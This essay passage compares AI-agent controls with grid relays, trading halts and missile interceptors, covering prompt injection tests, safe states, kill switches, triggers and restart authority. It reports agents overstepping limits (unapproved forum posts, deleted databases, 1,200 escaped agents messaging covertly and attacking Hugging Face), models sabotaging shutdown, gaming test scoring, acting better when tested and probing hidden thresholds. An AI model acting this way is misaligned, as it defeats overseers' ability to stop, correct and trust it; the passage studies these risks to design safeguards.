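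An agent can also exceed its task while staying within its permissions. In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze a colleague's technical question. The agent also posted an answer on the company's internal forum without the engineer's approval, The Information reported. A sandbox would not have prevented this if the agent needed access to the forum for its work.

Agents also have no single measured trigger like the impedance that a relay compares with its setting. They act on their interpretation of a request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize it to overwrite the project's shared history. Companies can add measured limits that work without interpreting the request, such as a maximum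 amount of spending or number of deletions per hour. An enforced capital limit would have stopped Knight's orders in the same way. Asking the agent how confident it is helps much less. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), points out that language models often misstate their confidence.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides commands in a web page or email that an agent will read in its ordinary work. An enemy can deceive a warship's radar too, but cannot use it to give the ship new orders. Screening helps, especially if the screening model never reads the outside material. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's own screening, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded.

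None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were ten repetitions of only 72 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, up to about 4 percent of others could still work. The attacks had been optimized against an older Claude model, and real attackers will adapt to the current one. Training a model to ignore hidden commands is useful, but Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that even several defenses together offer no guarantee. Removing the agent's access to sensitive data does more, because attackers who succeed then have less to steal.

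Agents change faster than the equipment in the other fields. A relay keeps its settings until an engineer changes them, but developers release new models every few months or weeks, and a new one may respond differently to the same request. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on July 17, 2026, and OpenAI had updated its screening by the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later. A company can stay on a version it has tested, repeat its own tests before switching even if the previous version has a good record, and start the new version with narrow permissions.

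The last difference is that tests may not show how an AI agent will behave in real use. When technicians feed artificial currents into a relay, it responds as it would to a real fault. A language model may detect that a scenario is artificial and behave better than it would at work. It may also try to exploit how the test is scored. Perez cites an outside investigation of the July escape, which found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program scoring their test worked.

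Developers can reduce this problem by testing agents on copies of real work and checking whether they behave the same way in use. Running more artificial tests does not help, and neither does screening requests if a model conceals its purpose. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which their reviewer does not check. Sandboxes and narrow credentials still limit the damage, because they work the same way whether or not the model recognizes a test.

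### The case for letting agents use judgment

Fixed rules cannot account for anything their writers left out, a weakness that agents may not share. A British jet descending toward its base met Patriot's criteria for a threat. At Knight, an agent might have connected the unread error e-mails with the firm's recent software changes.

Claude Code already uses a screening model that can check where code is being sent and whether the user asked for it. Sending code to a company's private storage is routine, but sending the same code to a public site may be a serious leak, and a rule that covers only the command has to allow both or block both. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The screening model blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next.

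Unlike relays, agents can also ask for help. Anthropic trains its models on ambiguous tasks and rewards them for pausing instead of guessing. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This is good evidence that the training affects behavior, but not that the agent asks at the right moments. According to The Decoder, Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of its pauses and sought approval before an action in only 11 percent. The agents that deleted Lemkin's and PocketOS's databases did not ask before doing so.

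An agent's judgment is safest when it can only narrow what a fixed limit allows. Wrongly refusing an action inside a sandbox wastes a little time, but if the agent can also decide to leave the sandbox, one misreading may destroy a database. Anthropic's product partly follows this principle. Its screening model is designed never to approve sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

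## Safe states, restarts and automatic stops for AI agents

Even an agent with narrow permissions will sometimes do damage, and someone will then have to stop it. How much stopping it helps depends on the state of the system at that point. A safe state is one in which people can leave the system without serious further harm, and not every system has one.

### Stopping a power line, a stock and a missile

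A power line with open breakers is usually in a safe state, because other lines can carry its load. The way back is also quick, because breakers often reclose automatically. They first have to wait until the air in the arc's path no longer conducts, or the fault will start again. A common rule of thumb gives the shortest wait, in cycles of the alternating current:

wait = 10.5 + (line voltage in kilovolts ÷ 34.5)

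After a fault on a 345,000-volt line, the breaker must stay open for at least 20.5 cycles, or about a third of a second in North America, before it recloses. If the fault is still there, the relay trips the breaker again. After one or more failed attempts, the breaker stays open until an operator intervenes.

Losing many lines is different, because hospitals and water pumps in the affected region can't go long without power. Operators also can't just close all the breakers again. They have to start power plants that need no outside supply, then add generators and customers in small steps that keep supply and demand matched. After the 2025 blackout, Spain's main grid was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day, more than 15 hours later.

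A halted stock can wait for minutes or hours, although investors who need to sell may lose money. It reopens through an auction, which picks the price at which the most shares change hands. Suppose these orders have built up during a pause:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | 200 | 1,600 | 200 |
| $94 | 500 | 1,300 | 500 |
| $93 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
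| $92 | 1,600 | 700 | 700 |

The stock reopens at $93, and everyone in the auction trades at that price, including buyers who would have paid $95.

Exchanges can also cancel completed trades, but this can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought a stock at an extreme price during the 2010 flash crash and sold a related fund to offset the risk. If the exchanges then canceled the purchase, the trader would still be bound by the sale. Fear of this can keep buyers away in the next crash, so exchanges cancel sparingly. After Knight Capital's faulty orders in 2012, they canceled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the losses on the rest.

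A missile has no safe state after launch. Operators can destroy a Patriot interceptor in flight, but the pieces fall on whatever is below. On March 9, 2026, an explosion over the Mahazza neighborhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, assess with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated Patriot interceptor was passing overhead at the time. They compared a video of the launch with the damage and calculated that the explosion's flash came 11 to 12 seconds after launch, at a height of no more than about 240 meters.

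Lewis and his colleagues think the interceptor's own warhead did most of the damage. They find it most plausible that the battery fired two interceptors at one target and the second misfired. Bahraini authorities say the interceptor hit a drone, but Lewis's team found no drone debris. The team considers it less likely that the battery fired at a false radar signal or that the interceptor missed a drone.

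The analysis does not establish whether the launch was automatic, but that hardly matters if the interceptor misfired. An operator who saw it veer off would have had about ten seconds to react, and destroying it sooner might only have harmed a different neighborhood.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

The safe state of an AI agent depends on its task. An agent drafting a report can safely stop at any moment. An agent moving a shop's customer records to a new database can stop while copying without losing anything, but if it stops after switching the website to the new database and before copying the last records, some customers can no longer log in. Database engineers have long had a partial remedy, the transaction, a group of changes that take effect all together or not at all. However, a transaction normally covers only one database, and it cannot recall an email the agent has already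 sent.

Stopping a trading agent between two related trades can leave a firm exposed to losses. Suppose the agent has bought $10 million of shares and is about to sell index futures of the same value to protect against a general fall in prices. If someone stops it between the two orders and the market then falls 3 percent, the firm loses about $300,000. Orders already waiting on an exchange can also trade after the agent stops, so many exchanges offer to cancel a firm's waiting orders when its connection drops.

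Stopping an agent can also harm the people who rely on it. If a hospital uses an agent to sort incoming messages by urgency and the agent is stopped, urgent messages may go unread until staff take over.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk AI system to a halt "in a safe state." As Perez points out, the law never defines that state or explains how to reach it. He compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant. Cutting the power to a reactor can cause the very explosion or leak that operators want to prevent, so they follow a set order. An agent is harder to shut down because several companies may control different parts of it:

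| Where to stop the agent | What can go wrong | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model's output | Instructions already issued may still run | Model provider |
| Its connections to tools | The agent's program may retry or find another tool | Company using the agent |
| The server running its program | The program can start again elsewhere | Company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
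| The servers running the model | The program keeps running, with some requests already sent | Model provider |
| The AI chips | Existing export rules cover buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Logs may be damaged | Utility or data center |

None of these stops undoes a payment, message or deletion that has already taken effect, so the order of the steps matters. For most agents, it would make sense to block new actions first, then cancel pending orders and save the logs, and shut down the program last. Perez found no law that sets such a sequence.

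### OpenAI's 35-second stop

Some of these controls already exist. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

If a stop takes 35 seconds to take effect, an agent that acts every two seconds could complete 17 more actions before its output stops. A group of 1,200 such agents, the number that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026, could complete about 20,000. Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second, so they would have grown by about $86 million during a 35-second stop.

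The time before the halt order usually matters more than the time after it. If people need ten minutes to notice a problem and decide to halt, a single agent takes 300 actions before the order and 17 after it. Shortening the stop from 35 seconds to five would prevent only 15 of those 317 actions, while an automatic trigger could prevent most of the first 300. The system also stops only the model's output, the first row of the table above. If the agent has already started a program that sends 100 requests a second, that program may continue until someone stops it separately.

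Perez would therefore require a delay between an agent's instruction and certain irreversible effects. For example, if a bank holds an agent's payments for 15 minutes, staff who stop the agent within 11 minutes of its first bad payment can still cancel every bad payment. He would limit such delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait, and he would make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous, such as when an agent isolates infected computers.

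Reid and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for agents that make deals between companies. A company can't reverse a contract alone once its agent has made it, so the companies should agree in advance on a cancellation period for valuable deals.

### Choosing a trigger

An automatic stop needs a measurable trigger. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes several signals to monitor in a future market where many AI agents trade services with each other in a controlled environment. These include sudden increases in transactions, one group of agents taking over a resource, and agents creating new tools unusually fast.

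After a mild breach, the system would raise the cost of transactions or limit how many requests certain agents could send. After a severe one, it would pause all non-essential activity. Full activity would resume once the anomaly had been explained and, if necessary, brought under control.

Transaction counts and similar measures are about as easy to track as a share price, but they can't be used to identify the cause of a change. If agents normally make 1,000 transactions a minute, a count of 5,000 could come from a runaway loop or the start of a holiday sale. Trading halts have the same weakness but are still useful, because a needless five-minute pause does little harm. A rough measure is likewise good enough for slowing agents down, but not for pausing an entire market, because a mistake there would do more harm.

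A trigger based on speed would also miss slow damage, just as a stock can gradually lose a fifth of its value without triggering a pause. Perez describes agents that leave their assigned task through small steps that each seem reasonable. He cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of such violations, on average nearly four steps in advance. Such a monitor has to examine the sequence of actions rather than their speed.

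The clearest triggers are events that should never happen. OpenAI meant to keep the 1,200 agents in its July test isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages by changing a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. A trigger set to a single unauthorized change could have stopped them at the first message, much as differential protection on a power line trips when two currents that should match do not. But someone has to think of the channel beforehand to set such a trigger.

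Reid and colleagues would also cap each agent's rate of actions, tool use and total resource use, though they concede that the right caps are hard to determine. An owner can get around a cap by running more agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each. A cap of 100 actions a minute per agent would therefore allow the average owner almost 9,000 actions a minute.

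Capping each owner would work better, but this requires a reliable way to identify owners. Tomašev and colleagues would make proof of ownership a condition of entering their market. They would also map which agents work together across the whole population, to detect groups with abilities that no single agent has. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has the infrastructure to do this on the open internet.

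### Agents that anticipate or resist a stop

If traders know what will trigger a halt, they may rush to sell before it happens. An AI agent could likewise rush through risky changes as it nears a limit, or stay just below the limit while doing harm. Both frameworks would therefore hide the triggers from the agents.

Agents that could test a fixed threshold freely would soon find it. Suppose the threshold lies between zero and 1,000 actions a minute. Each test at the midpoint halves the remaining range, so ten tests locate the threshold to within about one action a minute. Reviewing every breach would make such tests riskier for the agents, and changing the threshold at random would make the results less useful.

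Secrecy also makes planning harder for companies whose agents might stop without warning. A platform could publish what a pause does and how it ends while keeping the exact threshold secret.

Some models have gone further and sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their task. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models did this in up to 97 percent of runs, even when instructed to allow shutdown. These were 2025 models in artificial scenarios, and in a separate study with more realistic tasks the rate was about 16 percent. Even 16 percent is too high for a safeguard that depends on the agent's cooperation.

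In an AI agent, a language model only produces output, and a separate, ordinary program turns that output into actions. People can stop the program by revoking its passwords or cutting its connections, whatever the model writes. This works as long as the agent has no access to those controls and has not already copied itself elsewhere.

An agent can also stop too readily. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A system outside the agent should therefore verify who sent a halt order.

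### Stopping many agents at once

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) plans for much larger emergencies, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly. The loss of control can be accidental (for example, agents could set each other off in a cascade too fast for people to intervene) or adversarial, where an AI system deliberately works against human control.

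For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly. Against an adversary, officials would instead take increasingly severe steps, each requiring authorization, and keep them in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He divides the measures into three classes:

| Class | Reach | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Isolating a system, automatic kill switches |
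| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Shutting down computing clusters, disconnecting parts of a network |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and industrial production |

A Class 2 shutdown could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for such a shutdown, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

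Even a Class 1 stop could do serious harm if it shut down many computing clusters at once. The grid could suddenly lose a large amount of demand, as it did with the data centers in Northern Virginia in July 2026. Grid operators would need warning, and the clusters would have to reduce their power use in stages.

The same problem affects Gruetzemacher's rule that a compromised circuit breaker should leave systems disconnected. This is a sensible default for a coding agent, but if an agent controls a water plant, switching to a simple controller or a human operator would be safer than disconnecting everything.

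Responders may also not know at first whether an incident is an accident or an attack. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some accidents could look deliberate, but his framework doesn't cover detection or verification. In the July attack that Perez describes, Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents four days before OpenAI identified them as the source. Responders will often have to stop a system before they know which of Gruetzemacher's two plans applies.

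Stopping an AI system is easier to justify when people can manage without it for a while. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI outage, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorizing payments. He would also have institutions keep offline copies of essential records and practice restoring them. These preparations would be expensive, but they would also help after an ordinary software failure.

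### Authority to stop and restart

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement either to be able to stop something or to stop it when necessary, and only three of those apply to an AI system in operation. The EU's stop requirement is one of them, but it gives no public authority the power to trigger a stop.

He also examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models, and found no stop in about 80 percent. In 35 incidents involving highly autonomous systems, a stop was possible in principle but not available. In 30 of these, the technology was missing rather than the legal authority. The database leaves out most harms that someone quietly prevented, so the 80 percent figure probably overstates how often stops fail. Even so, the 35 cases support his proposal that every company controlling part of an agent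 should have to maintain a working way to stop it.

A manual stop works only if someone uses it. On February 27, 2026, an escalator at a subway station near Boston caught a man's clothing and trapped him. Passengers went past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit agency then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Perez wants equipment controlled by AI agents to have a similar manual stop that anyone present can use. Staff would need to practice using it.

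The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, end a user's access, block a pattern of use, and shut a system down. After certain incidents, the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit for an order and no conditions for resuming.

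This gap is serious because a stop without an end condition can last for years, as the Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot crews did. Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless officials show they are still needed. Each order would also specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that a company has met them.

He found no such rule in force, so governments and companies have had to improvise. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It then trained a filter to block the method, the government tested the fix, and full access returned on July 1. Anthropic considered the danger too narrow to justify the order.

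On September 20, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed on October 1, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI handled the restart itself, although the company that knew the systems best also had the most to gain from restarting them.

An automatic restart is riskier for an AI agent than for a power line. A breaker can reclose to test whether a fault has cleared, but a hostile agent might prepare for the restart and use a few seconds of restored access to copy itself elsewhere. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. In this mode, a company's agent might be able to read files but not change them while staff check for unfinished work and restore its permissions one at a time.
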